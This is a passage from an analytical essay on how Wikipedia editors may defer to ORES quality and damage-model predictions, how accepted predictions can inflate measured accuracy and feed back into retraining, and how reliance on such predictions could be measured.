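Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight, an administrator with 156,000 edits, made the comment that came closest to describing grading. She looks for Stub and Start articles and improves them until they reach C-class. She said she would stop when the rating changed to C, but would "still have to use my brain to make a decision". Smith and colleagues take this to mean that her own idea of a C-class article matters more than the prediction. That is a fair reading, but the prediction would still influence when she considered stopping.

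A director of engineering at the Foundation said the community was protective of the idea that people should make the final decisions about content. One developer would have welcomed a very accurate bot based on ORES, provided that somebody had a "stop" button. Smith and colleagues recommend that people have the final say in individual decisions and be reminded to rely on their own judgement instead of accepting a model's output by default. They evidently thought people might defer to models in this way, but they didn't measure how often it happens. When they posted a draft on the Village Pump, a Wikipedia discussion forum, editors replied that human authority was absolutely critical.

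Interviews are good evidence of what people value and how they believe they work, but poor evidence of how often they defer to a prediction, because they may not realise they have done it. The paper also gives the full names of eight of the 16 interviewees, and few people would want to admit to careless work under their own name. The researchers had trouble recruiting newcomers and people who don't know how Wikipedia operates, and these groups may be the most likely to trust a prediction.

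Even an editor with a firm opinion may not act on it if the tool makes that awkward. Halfaker told the interviewers that Huggle, the anti-vandalism tool, makes it easy to undo an edit but has no button for improving one. Patrollers therefore often undo edits they consider almost good. Someone looking only at the reverts could easily mistake this for deference to the model's prediction.

### Correcting the models

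Complaints have sometimes led to repairs. Halfaker and Geiger describe a case on Italian Wikipedia, where a volunteer called Rotpunkt had asked for a damage model. Once it was running, Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report its mistakes. Within hours, they were sorting the false alarms by theme, including corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha" as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in other languages, but in Italian it means "has". The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words, and the new version clearly improved. Wikimedia's *Status update June 3rd 2017* (2017) reports a general way to make such exceptions, which also covered Hungarian.

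A patroller who saw a single flag on a corrected verb might have dismissed it as a fluke. The fault became obvious only when several people compared their examples. Assessors rarely have a similar collection of mistaken quality predictions to compare.

Basque Wikipedia had no history of grading articles, so a volunteer worked with the ORES team to choose a varied sample for editors to grade. After the article-quality model had been in use for a year, the volunteer noticed that it seemed to give too much weight to category links, which file an article under its topics. The developers removed these links from the model's features and retrained it. The new version did slightly worse in tests, but editors reported that it matched their understanding of quality better.

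These results can both be right. Careful editors may add more categories, so counting categories can help predict a grade. But editors don't consider an article good because it has many categories, and a model that counts them can overrate a thin article that has many of them. The Basque editors gave up a little measured accuracy because they disagreed with how the model achieved it. Halfaker and Geiger don't give the size of the drop in accuracy or the number of editors who preferred the new version.

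While Portuguese Wikipedia's article-quality model was being developed, a volunteer editor, He7d3r, contributed features based on a list of vague or exaggerated words, such as the Portuguese for "visionary" and "brilliant". These words are at least a rough sign of promotional writing, which the English model mostly does not measure.

In 2017, editors regraded old articles to audit ORES's article-quality predictions. The system's developer did not take part, to avoid biasing the result. No outcome seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the editors found the predictions reliable.

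Dutch Wikipedia editors objected to an article-quality model before they had one. When Ciell, one of two volunteers who wanted the model, proposed it in a central discussion forum, the first responses were very negative. Editors argued that an algorithm couldn't measure the aspects of quality they cared about, and that a model made for English Wikipedia wouldn't suit their language or standards. They became more receptive when they learned that the model could be trained on Dutch grades and that only editors who opted in would see its predictions, and they then approved a trial.

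Training the model on Dutch grades dealt with the second objection, but the agreement did not show that a model could measure what Dutch editors valued. Making the tool optional also has limited effect, because if an editor copies a prediction into an article's grade, people who never installed the tool will see that grade too.

On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which automatically reverted edits if their ORES damage score passed a cutoff. The cutoff was so low that, according to Smith and colleagues, about three-quarters of the edits the bot identified as damaging were not. Confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES rated their edits as damaging, and the team didn't understand the complaints until someone mentioned the bot. Editors then reviewed the bot's mistakes together and agreed that it should stop.

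Halfaker and Geiger write that a volunteer administrator quickly stopped PatruBOT by blocking its account, but Smith and colleagues report that it ran for weeks and that the community couldn't turn it off. Perhaps the block came quickly, but editors needed weeks to identify the cause and agree on what to do. Another bot, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher cutoff, so the community still allowed automatic reverts after rejecting PatruBOT's error rate.

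The complaints came from people whose own edits had disappeared, so they don't show how quickly editors would notice a bot like AussieBot overwriting grades.

ORES also let people question a prediction by changing one fact about an edit and requesting a new score. In Halfaker and Geiger's example, the damage model gives an edit a 6.1 per cent chance of being damaging if its author is registered and 8.8 per cent if not. Soon after ORES launched, editors complained that it was biased against unregistered contributors, and the developers used this technique to investigate. One type of model flagged nearly every edit when they marked the author as unregistered. A model based on gradient boosting could still separate good edits from bad, and the developers reduced the problem.

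According to a September 2023 ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, this technique did not appear to work on the service that replaced the ORES servers. Halfaker called the technique "very useful as an auditing tool". Wiki Education had used it to suggest improvements to students but had stopped using it in its dashboard by then. Halfaker and Warncke-Wang's article-quality code no longer has a maintainer, so an editor who found a fault like the Basque one today might have trouble getting it fixed.

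### Tools for checking the damage model

*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors usually give feedback on a model after noticing one bad prediction while doing something else. A single mistake doesn't show whether the model makes it often. Wikimedia's *Status Update (May 2, 2018)* reports that the Foundation's ORES team was working on an auditing system called JADE. ORES-Inspect and Wikibench, both by groups that included university researchers and Halfaker, take different approaches to the same problem.

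ORES-Inspect lets editors look for patterns in the damage model's errors on English Wikipedia. It covers 35.6 million non-bot edits from 2019, with the prediction ORES made for each at the time. An editor might select newcomers' edits to short articles, read some of them and label each as damaging or not. The editor could then compare the results with those for experienced editors to check whether the model is unfair to newcomers.

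To avoid making people read thousands of correct predictions, the tool shows only edits where the model and the community disagreed.

| | Editors reverted the edit | Editors did not revert it |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted damage | Not shown | Shown as "Unexpected Consensus" |
| Model predicted no damage | Shown as "Unexpected Reverts" | Not shown |

ORES-Inspect makes errors easier to find by showing edits on which the model and the community disagree, but it leaves out the errors that matter most for deference. If the model wrongly flags a good edit and a patroller trusts the flag and reverts the edit, the model and the community agree, so the tool won't show it. It also misses damage that neither the model nor any editor caught.

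It isn't clear that many people have used the tool, and no count of users or completed audits seems to be available. In 2024 Levonian and colleagues still planned to interview editors and share audit results. The project timeline they publish with their code ends with a presentation in June 2024.

Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested Wikibench, a tool for labelling edits, by asking 12 English Wikipedia editors to use it for a week and offering each of them $150. An add-on let the editors label edits while patrolling. They recorded whether each edit was damaging, whether its author had meant well and how confident they were in those judgments. The first person's answer became a provisional shared label, which anyone could change or discuss. Everyone's answer stayed on record, so later readers could see who had disagreed. A talk-page grade, by contrast, gives only one class, so readers can't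 tell from it how close the decision was.

The participants labelled 757 edits, and at least two people labelled 57 per cent of them. All 12 participants gave more than the required 50 labels, and half gave more than 150. One said it was enlightening to hear a more experienced editor explain why they had reached a different conclusion.

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether the shared labels represented more than these participants' opinions. They took 33 edits on which Wikibench disagreed with an older system, in which one person had labelled each edit alone. Five other editors discussed the edits without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. A second opinion and discussion can evidently change a judgement even about whether an edit is damaging, which is usually easier to decide than whether an article is a C or a B.

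The researchers then used the labels to compare ORES with a newer model, Revert Risk. Given one damaging and one harmless edit picked at random, ORES scores the damaging one higher about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for Revert Risk. Wikimedia's developers had found that Revert Risk did better when they tested the models on past reverts. Both results could be correct, because people revert edits for reasons other than damage. In one case, an editor removed vandalism and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Revert Risk correctly predicted that the repair would be reverted, but the participants and ORES correctly classified it as harmless.

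This test somewhat favours ORES, which learned from the same kind of labels. Participants who patrolled with flags switched on would also have seen ORES's prediction for an edit before labelling it, and those labelling edits from the shared list could see other people's labels first. Wikibench is a good way to reveal disagreements, but its labels don't show what each person would have decided alone.

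### How far auditors resemble other editors

English Wikipedia had about 66,000 active editors a month in 2019, and only a tiny fraction of them appear in these cases. The editors in these cases care unusually strongly about how the models work. Ten of the 12 Wikibench participants patrolled every day, Rotpunkt had asked for the model that he later helped to correct, and the Basque volunteer had helped to design theirs. An assessor who accepts predictions without reading the articles finds no errors to report.

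Most of these cases come from Halfaker and Geiger, who chose them to illustrate how ORES let communities take part in machine learning. This adds to the problem, because a paper with that aim is more likely to include complaints that led to a better model than complaints nobody answered or faults nobody noticed.

An editor who audits a model may not check it closely the rest of the time. Someone who looks for mistakes during an audit has a different aim when clearing fifty ungraded articles on another evening, and could then accept a predicted B as readily as anyone else. The Basque editors had used their model for a year before the problem with categories led to a correction.

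A few auditors can still protect everyone who uses a model, because removing a faulty feature changes its predictions for all of them. This works best for mistakes that recur. Removing "ha" from a list fixed a whole class of false alarms on Italian Wikipedia, but no similar repair would enable a model to detect that the lighthouse article's history stops in 1910. The corrections show that editors are able and willing to overrule a model, but they are almost no evidence of how often ordinary assessors do so.

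### Who decides under the current rules

Wikipedia's communities make their own editorial decisions. Halfaker and Geiger explain that Wikimedia Foundation employees run the servers but don't decide what articles should contain. The ORES team decided which models to offer and could change or remove them, while each community chose how to use the scores. On English Wikipedia, a volunteer group that approves bots can also shut down one that acts against consensus.

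The most detailed recent rules on automated predictions concern AI-written text. English Wikipedia largely prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles, according to its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Editors enforcing this have to work out which text came from a model, and they could be tempted to rely on a software detector's score instead of assessing the text themselves. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing tells editors not to rely solely on detectors, which do better than chance but make a significant number of errors.

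A policy adopted in August 2025 lets an administrator quickly delete an AI-generated article if it meets certain criteria, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. The policy uses only the most objective signs of AI writing, and the many weaker signs don't justify speedy deletion by themselves. A detector's score may prompt an editor to look more closely, but the editor shouldn't rely on it alone.

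Wiki Education has been more willing to rely on a detector. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation ran Pangram on 3,078 new articles from its programmes, and the software flagged 178, about 6 per cent. The organisation considers Pangram highly accurate for Wikipedia text. It used the scores to look for a problem across its own programmes, whereas an editor who nominates an article for deletion may get somebody's work removed.

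Even when people make the decision, they may not have read the text. The guideline on presumptive removal lets editors revert a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the person has a history of using AI. They must link to a discussion that justifies the removal, and the person must meet further conditions. If they propose deleting a whole article, an uninvolved administrator checks after five days that the proposal meets the requirements. Any editor can restore the content, but only after closely reviewing it and its sources.

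Under these rules, editors are expected to give a public reason, and someone is responsible for anything restored to an article. But an assessor can save a predicted B rating for the lighthouse article without giving a reason.

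## What happens when accepted predictions become training data

After an assessor saves a predicted B for an article, the grade looks like any other. A researcher who tests the article-quality model against talk-page grades will count the B as a correct prediction. A new model trained on those grades will learn to predict a B for similar articles. The effect on training is probably small so far on English Wikipedia, because Wikimedia has stopped retraining the older model, but the effect on testing doesn't depend on retraining.

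| Step in the loop | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| A tool shows or prefills the predicted class | Several tools do this |
| An assessor accepts it without judging the article | Likely, but nobody seems to have counted |
| The talk page shows it as the assessor's own grade | The banner has no field for a prediction |
| A researcher or developer collects the grade as a label | The published selection rules would let it through |
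| A new model learns from it | Possible since 2015, with an unknown number of such labels |

### Why the model can look better than it is

Let a be the share of articles for which editors working alone would choose the predicted class, and d the share for which they simply accept the prediction. The share of recorded grades that match the model is then:

observed match = d + (1 − d)a

If assessors agree with the model on 60% of the articles they judge themselves (a = 0.6) and accept its prediction for 30% of all articles (d = 0.3), then of every 100 articles, all 30 accepted grades match the prediction, as do 42 of the other 70. The observed match rate is 0.72, though the model has not improved. Eighteen of the 30 accepted grades would have matched without deference, so the other 12 account for the whole rise from 0.6 to 0.72.

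The formula assumes that assessors accept predictions equally often whether an article is easy or hard for the model to grade, which is doubtful. If they mostly accept predictions for stubs, where the model matches about 85 per cent of grades, accepting 30 in 100 adds 4.5 percentage points to the match rate. If they mostly accept them where it matches 40 per cent, as it does for B articles, accepting the same share adds 18. The formula also leaves out anchoring, in which an editor reads the article but shifts their grade towards the prediction, and this raises the match rate too. On the other hand, a third of the articles in a balanced test set are Good or Featured Articles. Their grades come from formal reviews, so overall accuracy would rise by less than the formula suggests.

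Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of inflation in their labelling experiment. They scored language models against labels from people who had seen the models' suggestions and against labels from unaided people. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. For some labels, F1 was as much as 0.56 higher when the people had seen the suggestions. The categories were very subjective, so the inflation would probably be smaller for grades on a familiar scale.

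Accepting predictions can also hide a model's decline. If the model's agreement with independent human grades (a) falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the share of grades that editors copy from the model (d) rises from 0 to 0.2, the observed match between predictions and grades stays at 0.6. Anyone who checked the model against new grades would conclude that its accuracy had not changed.

The published figures for English Wikipedia don't rise steadily. ORES matched fewer grades in TeBlunthuis's 2020 sample than in 2017, then more in the 2024 test by Das and colleagues. If acceptance had spread quickly and nothing else had changed, the figures should have risen. But the samples differ, and a worsening model could have offset any increase from acceptance.

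Deference can also bias comparisons between models. In the 2024 test, ORES beat a random forest by about seven points in English. If some of the test grades were ORES predictions that editors had accepted, part of that lead comes from matching ORES's output against its own earlier predictions. TeBlunthuis thought it safe to assume that grades are accurate when editors assign them, but deference would undermine that assumption.

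### Whether retraining would correct the errors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new defaults and uses it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with repeated retraining, the model settles into a stable state if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the penalty used in training has a suitable mathematical shape. Without these conditions, the model can keep changing forever.

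A model may still not be correct when retraining stops changing its predictions. "Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.70 when the prediction is 0.50, and rises by 0.02 for every 0.10 that the prediction rises above 0.50. Retraining settles at a prediction of 0.75. The coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time, so the data match the prediction, but the prediction itself helped raise the chance of heads from 0.70.

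Grades differ from the coin because an accepted prediction replaces a judgement instead of adding to it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses labels that mix the model's prediction with a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. For grades, the stable signal would be the average score that editors would give without help. If assessors accept a share d of predictions, and developers train only on the new grades, Hardt's equation becomes:

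new model's score = (1 − d) × editors' unaided average + d × old model's score

Each retraining therefore multiplies the old error by d. Suppose unaided editors would give articles like the lighthouse one an average score of 2.4, on the scale where C is 2 and B is 3, while the model gives them 3. With d at 0.3, the next three models score them 2.58, 2.45 and 2.42, so the error soon fades. With d at 0.9, the third model still scores them 2.84. If assessors accept every prediction, the score stays at 3. Hardt shows that the influence can also vary from case to case, so errors would last longest on the articles where assessors accept predictions most often.

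This reassuring result relies on averages, but assessors accept a single class. Suppose that careful editors would grade 60 of 100 similar articles C and 40 of them B, while the model predicts B for all of them. If assessors accept 30 predictions, the talk pages will show 58 Bs and 42 Cs. A model trained on those grades will predict B again, and its measured accuracy on these articles will be 58 per cent instead of 40. With these numbers, each retrained model will repeat the mistake if assessors accept more than one prediction in six. Older grades in the training data would weaken the effect.

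The mistake in this example persists without growing, but errors can grow in other settings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose decisions make a good outcome 20 per cent more or less likely. The model starts out unbiased, but with retraining its errors for two groups grow in opposite directions, levelling off at about 0.2 after some 10,000 steps. Errors in article grades would grow this way only if predictions changed the articles themselves or pushed assessors beyond the predicted class.

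*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies a setup closer to Wikipedia's. In each round, the developers keep all earlier examples and add new ones, some labelled by people and some by the current model. Retraining in this way made classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

How strong this influence can become before it causes problems still depends on assumptions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, reports a proof that generative models trained on their own output stabilize if the share of generated data stays small enough. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist when predictions have a strong effect. Hardt gets a more hopeful result by assuming that some independent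 signal always remains. On Wikipedia, that signal comes from editors who still read the articles.

### How often Wikimedia retrains its models

The older article-quality models now running on Lift Wing get no new training or code updates, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's notes on the software. The predictions that assessors accept now are therefore not used to retrain these models.

Earlier versions of the model could have learned from accepted predictions, though probably not many. The published label set for English, *English Wikipedia Quality Asssessment Dataset*, has two versions. The first has 30,272 articles from February 2015, the year ORES launched, so it contains few accepted predictions, if any. The second has 32,460 articles from September 2017 and could include about two years of grades given after the launch. The English model's file name contains Warncke-Wang's username,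 which suggests it learned from one of these sets.

Developers have rebuilt the English model more than once, according to a change log on PyUp, a software security site. The listed reasons include a new way of counting images and a newer version of the underlying software. A rebuild can reuse the old grades, and the Foundation's notes explain how to skip downloading them again. Developers also removed revisions from before 2014, according to another entry. This would raise the share of labels from the ORES years, but the entry doesn't list the language editions affected.

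Neither the description of the label set nor TeBlunthuis's account of the 2020 sample mentions removing grades set by bots or with tools such as Rater. TeBlunthuis selected pages that a member of at least one WikiProject had assessed. Even if that rule excluded grades set by bots, it would keep predictions that a person had accepted.

The labels have other faults. *A Hybrid Model for Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (Shen, Qi and Baldwin, 2017) mentions an empty article labelled Featured in a set of about 30,000 articles. Such errors are fairly random, so they partly cancel out in training. But when editors accept wrong predictions, the new labels repeat the model's own mistakes, and more data of this kind won't cancel them out.

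The language-agnostic model is less exposed because it has only six weights and a table of typical counts for each language edition. Isaac expected to retrain it rarely and perhaps update the table once a year, though nobody had discussed a schedule. Recorded grades still influence the model. Isaac drew on models trained on grades when choosing the weights, according to Wikimedia's research page, and adjusted the boundaries between classes to fit editors' grades better.

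Wikimedia may retrain more often in future. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) announces recommendations on how often to do so, based on tests with data from different dates, but doesn't mention article quality. If developers train a successor on recent talk-page grades, those grades will come from years when Rater could fill in the class. The successor could be far better at analysing articles than the old model and still reproduce some of its systematic errors. With d at 0.3, it would start with 30 per cent of the old model's average error.

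### Editing to the score

Predictions can also change the articles. An editor who wants the lighthouse article to score higher could research its last keepers, or could split two sections and add some links. The second method is quicker and raises the score just as much.

Wikimedia's research page warns that simple rule-based scores could cause "undesirable feedback loops" if they become part of editing workflows. The scores have already begun to enter these workflows. Isaac wrote a script that shows English Wikipedia's editors an article's score and suggests what most needs improvement, and Wiki Education's tool gives students similar advice. TeBlunthuis also warns that quality indexes might shape editing in ways that defeat the indexes' purpose.

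It is unclear whether editors pad articles because of a score. Das and colleagues found that predicted quality rose slowly up to 2022 in most of the nine language editions they examined, which they attribute to editors expanding articles. That is the most likely explanation, but padding would produce the same rise.

Some counts are wrong even when editors do nothing to distort them. Articles about sport often have a small flag beside each player's name, and these flags can count as images. The second version of the language-agnostic model ignores icons that templates insert, so the number of images needed for full marks fell from five to two.

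That model also scores each article relative to others in the same language edition. In an example from Das and colleagues, the 95th percentile is 14 categories, so an article with five gets 0.36 for that feature. If editors added categories to raise their articles' scores until the 95th percentile reached 20, the next update of the table would lower the first article's score for that feature to 0.25, even if nobody had edited it.

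Language models make it much easier to pad an article. Ross lists invented citations among their typical failures, and the article-quality model counts an invented footnote the same as a real one. If an assessor then accepts the predicted B, the padded article becomes a training example of a B-class article. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) examines the general case, in which people adapt to a model that also labels its own training data. No one seems to have looked for this on Wikipedia.

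### Where the work goes

Hardt notes that some predictions are self-fulfilling, while others are self-defeating, such as traffic forecasts that send every driver down the same road. Quality predictions could be either. If the model underrates the lighthouse article, SuggestBot may send it to an editor who improves it or sees that the low score was wrong. An overrated article doesn't get this attention, so overestimates should last longer than underestimates. This is a guess about how the tools work together, and it would be worth testing.

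Acceptance could also make different subjects share one standard. WikiProjects develop criteria to suit their own topics, but the English model learns a single set of patterns from all their grades. A model that counts images may underrate a thorough article on an abstract part of mathematics, which is much harder to illustrate than some other topics. Mathematicians who grade the article themselves can allow for that. If they accept the prediction instead, their project's standard moves towards the average without anyone deciding that it should. Since 2023 most projects have shared one grade per article, which makes such a change harder to notice. No one appears to have compared projects' grades before and after their members began to see predictions.

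### Smaller language editions

English Wikipedia had a large number of human grades before ORES existed, but many smaller editions had almost none, so accepted predictions could soon outnumber independent grades there.

Basque editors had graded only Featured Articles, which they chose by vote, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Train/test article quality model for euwiki* (2017). To build a model, they produced 398 new labels, including 39 with no class, most of them for lists. Only 44 of the articles were Bs, so a single mistaken B would have made up more than 2 per cent of that class. The editors assigned these labels in a separate grading exercise before the model existed, so its predictions could not have influenced them.

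Once the model was running, a volunteer asked whether a bot could write its scores on talk pages. An engineer replied that this would not be technically difficult, but did not say whether it was a good idea. The discussion contains no record of anyone building the bot. If someone had, nearly every grade on Basque Wikipedia would have been a prediction, and a developer who later collected those grades as labels would have had a d close to 1, where errors hardly fade.

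An edition with few assessors also has few people who might notice bad scores. Das and colleagues tested the language-agnostic model only on English and French, which they call a limitation, although Isaac reports an evaluation on Arabic as well. On Vietnamese Wikipedia, bots made as many as 92 per cent of the revisions in a single year and created many very short articles. A percentile taken from such articles gives a low threshold, so the model also has minimum standards, which the researchers chose partly by inspecting the data.

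Predictions can introduce a scale that a community has rejected. Dutch editors voted against a quality scale in 2006, as the volunteer Ciell recalls in *Build article quality model for Dutch Wikipedia* (Halfak, 2019). They marked stubs and excellent articles but did not grade the articles in between. Halfaker found no Dutch scale to train a model on and suggested translating the English one.

The change log on PyUp lists Dutch models with a sample of "probable D, C, and B-class articles for review" and a Dutch model trained on manual labels. Apparently an early model selected articles that probably belonged in the middle quality classes, and people then checked them. The log doesn't show whether the reviewers could see the model's guesses. If they could, the guesses may have influenced the grades used to train the next model, before any Dutch editor had used a prediction to grade an article.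 Halfaker reported on Wikimedia Phabricator in March 2022 that the Dutch model was done.

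## How deference could be measured

Nobody seems to have estimated how often assessors accept the article-quality model's predictions. The assessors' grades and the model are both public, so anyone can count how often the recorded and predicted grades match. But to measure deference, researchers also have to know or estimate which grade an assessor would have chosen without seeing the prediction.

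### Why rising agreement proves little

Suppose 65 per cent of new grades match the model's predictions one year and 73 per cent match five years later. Assessors may be deferring more, or developers may have improved the model, so that careful readers agree with it more often.

Easier articles would have the same effect. Say the model matches 85 per cent of the grades that assessors give to stubs and 45 per cent of the rest. If stubs go from half of all newly graded articles to 70 per cent, the overall match rate rises from 65 to 73 per cent, although nobody grades any differently:

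0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.65

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.73

Shared criteria can also raise agreement between assessors and the model. The model was trained on grades from many WikiProjects, so it roughly predicts the grade an average past assessor would give. If projects replace their own standards with a common one, an assessor who has never seen a prediction will probably grade more like that average.

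Asking assessors how much they rely on the model would give only a rough measure of their deference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.43).

### Comparing first and final grades

A better approach is to get a grade from the assessor, show them the prediction, and let them change their mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 of them worked in this way. Researchers can then calculate the weight an assessor puts on the advice:

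weight on advice = (final − first) / (predicted − first)

A weight of 0 means the assessor ignored the prediction, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that this weight separates people who moved towards a model's answer from people who were already close to it. The table applies the formula to grades, using the same class numbers as the weighted sum.

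| First grade | Predicted class | Final grade | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (1) | B (3) | C (2) | 0.5 |
| Start (1) | B (3) | B (3) | 1 |
| C (2) | B (3) | B (3) | 1 |
| C (2) | B (3) | Start (1) | −1 |
| B (3) | B (3) | B (3) | Undefined |

Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved, on average, about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice. They also cite a study in which general practitioners moved about 54 per cent of the way towards an AI system's estimates of cancer risk.

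The ratio works less well for grades than for percentages. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it can be unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, which will often happen on a six-class scale. An assessor who chooses C and then sees a B has no grade in between to choose, so the ratio will nearly always be 0 or 1.

Some researchers replace negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, which can hide strong reactions against the advice. Rosbach and colleagues also discuss a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

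|final − first| / (|final − predicted| + |final − first|)

But for the assessor who lowered their rating from C to Start after seeing a prediction of B, this measure gives 1/3, as if the prediction had partly persuaded them, even though they moved away from it.

The formula also treats the classes as evenly spaced, but TeBlunthuis found that they are not. If the step from C to B were twice as large as the step from Start to C, the weight in the table's top row would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

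The switch rate avoids the problem of spacing because it only counts how often people change their answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it as how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. The rate depends on which cases researchers include in the denominator. Suppose assessors first agree with the model on 60 of 100 articles, then switch to its prediction on 12 of the other 40. They have switched on 12 per cent of all articles, but on 30 per cent of those where they first disagreed with the model.

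Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the disagreements. They call the result the reliance level, γ:

γ = P(final = predicted | first ≠ predicted)

This measure comes closest to deference as defined here, provided the assessor would have recorded the same first grade if they had never seen a prediction.

### Measuring whether people follow the right predictions

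A reliance level of 30 per cent is neither good nor bad in itself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two measures that depend on who was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to a correct prediction / all cases with a wrong first answer and a correct prediction

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite a wrong prediction / all cases with a correct first answer and a wrong prediction

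Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100 per cent for a person who always knew when to follow the AI system. Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI system gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 30 per cent and relative self-reliance was 72 per cent. These participants ignored a lot of good advice, and measuring over-reliance alone would not have shown this.

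Someone has to decide what counts as a correct article grade, and the best available standard is probably the grade that several experienced assessors agree on without seeing the prediction. Here is an invented set of 100 articles on which assessors' first grades differ from the predicted class.

| Class chosen by the panel | Articles | Assessor switches to the prediction | Assessor keeps the first grade |
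|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The assessor's first grade | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Some other class | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is 20/40 = 0.50, relative self-reliance is 27/45 = 0.60, and the reliance level is 45/100 = 0.45. Neither of Schemmer's measures counts the 15 articles in the bottom row, where the assessor's first choice and the model's prediction differed and both were wrong. This can't happen with hotel reviews, which are either genuine or fake, but it could be common with six classes. For example, the assessor might first choose Start and the model predict B, when the panel chose C.

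Guo and colleagues go further and ask why people fall short. They compare actual decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the case, the person's own first answer and the model's. In the example, assessors get 47 of the 100 grades right. They would get 45 right by always keeping their first grade and 40 by always switching. Suppose the ideal assessor would get 65 right, and an ideal assessor who had to switch exactly 45 times would get 64. The most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two grades is then 65 − 45 = 20, and the losses are:

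reliance loss = (65 − 64) / 20 = 0.05

discrimination loss = (64 − 47) / 20 = 0.85

These assessors switch about as often as they should, but on the wrong articles. Persuading them to trust the model less would hardly help.

Guo and colleagues found much the same thing when they reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that people relied too heavily on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this harmed their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. The method's weakness is that nobody can observe the ideal decision-maker, so the best possible score has to be estimated. Because every article is different, that estimate can easily overfit a single sample, and Guo and colleagues recommend calculating an upper and a lower bound.

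### Seven possible designs

These measures need an initial grade, which ordinary talk pages don't have. Some of the designs below collect one, and the others estimate the influence of predictions without it.

| Design | Data | Comparison | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the prediction at random | New grades from volunteers | Match rates with the prediction hidden and shown | Seeing some predictions doesn't change how people grade other articles | Volunteers may be unusually careful |
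| Ask for a grade first | A first and a final grade for each article | Grades before and after the prediction appears | Giving a first grade doesn't affect the final one | It makes assessors judge the article for themselves |
| Plant known errors | Articles already graded by a panel | Wrong grades with and without the wrong prediction | The errors resemble those assessors normally see | Too many errors may make people suspicious |
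| Regrade blind | Old versions of graded articles | Recorded grades and new independent ones | Old and new assessors use the same standard | People often disagree about grades anyway |
| Compare near-ties | Recorded grades and recalculated probabilities | Articles on either side of the point where the label changes | Nothing else changes at that point | It says little about clear predictions |
| Use a model update | Grades from before and after the update | Articles whose label changed and articles whose label didn't | Other changes affect both groups equally | Updates are rare |
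| Follow people who adopt Rater | Editors' grading histories | Grades before and after adoption, and those of non-adopters | Adopters would otherwise have changed as non-adopters did | People may adopt Rater when they start grading different articles |

### Hiding the prediction at random

Random hiding gives the clearest answer because the two groups of articles differ only by chance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with this design in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of hearings. The researchers knew the recommendation for every hearing, including those where the judge did not see it.

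The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of 943 hearings where it was hidden and 75.5 per cent of 948 where it was shown. The difference was about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement in the second group would have happened without the recommendation, so the 75.5 per cent figure alone would overstate how often the judge deferred to the algorithm. Showing the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

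Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that this trial evaluated only one judge. In their own trial, teams of child protection workers, about 170 workers in all, decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could look at an algorithm's risk score for a randomly chosen set of families, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

Assessors won't always look at the prediction. The Rater script displays it with a probability in the lower right-hand corner of its window, and the script's Wikipedia page says it may be inaccurate, "occasionally wildly so". If showing the prediction raised the match rate by 12 percentage points, but assessors looked at it only 73 per cent of the time, the rise when they did look would be 12 / 0.73, or about 16 points. This assumes that the prediction has no effect when assessors don't look at it.

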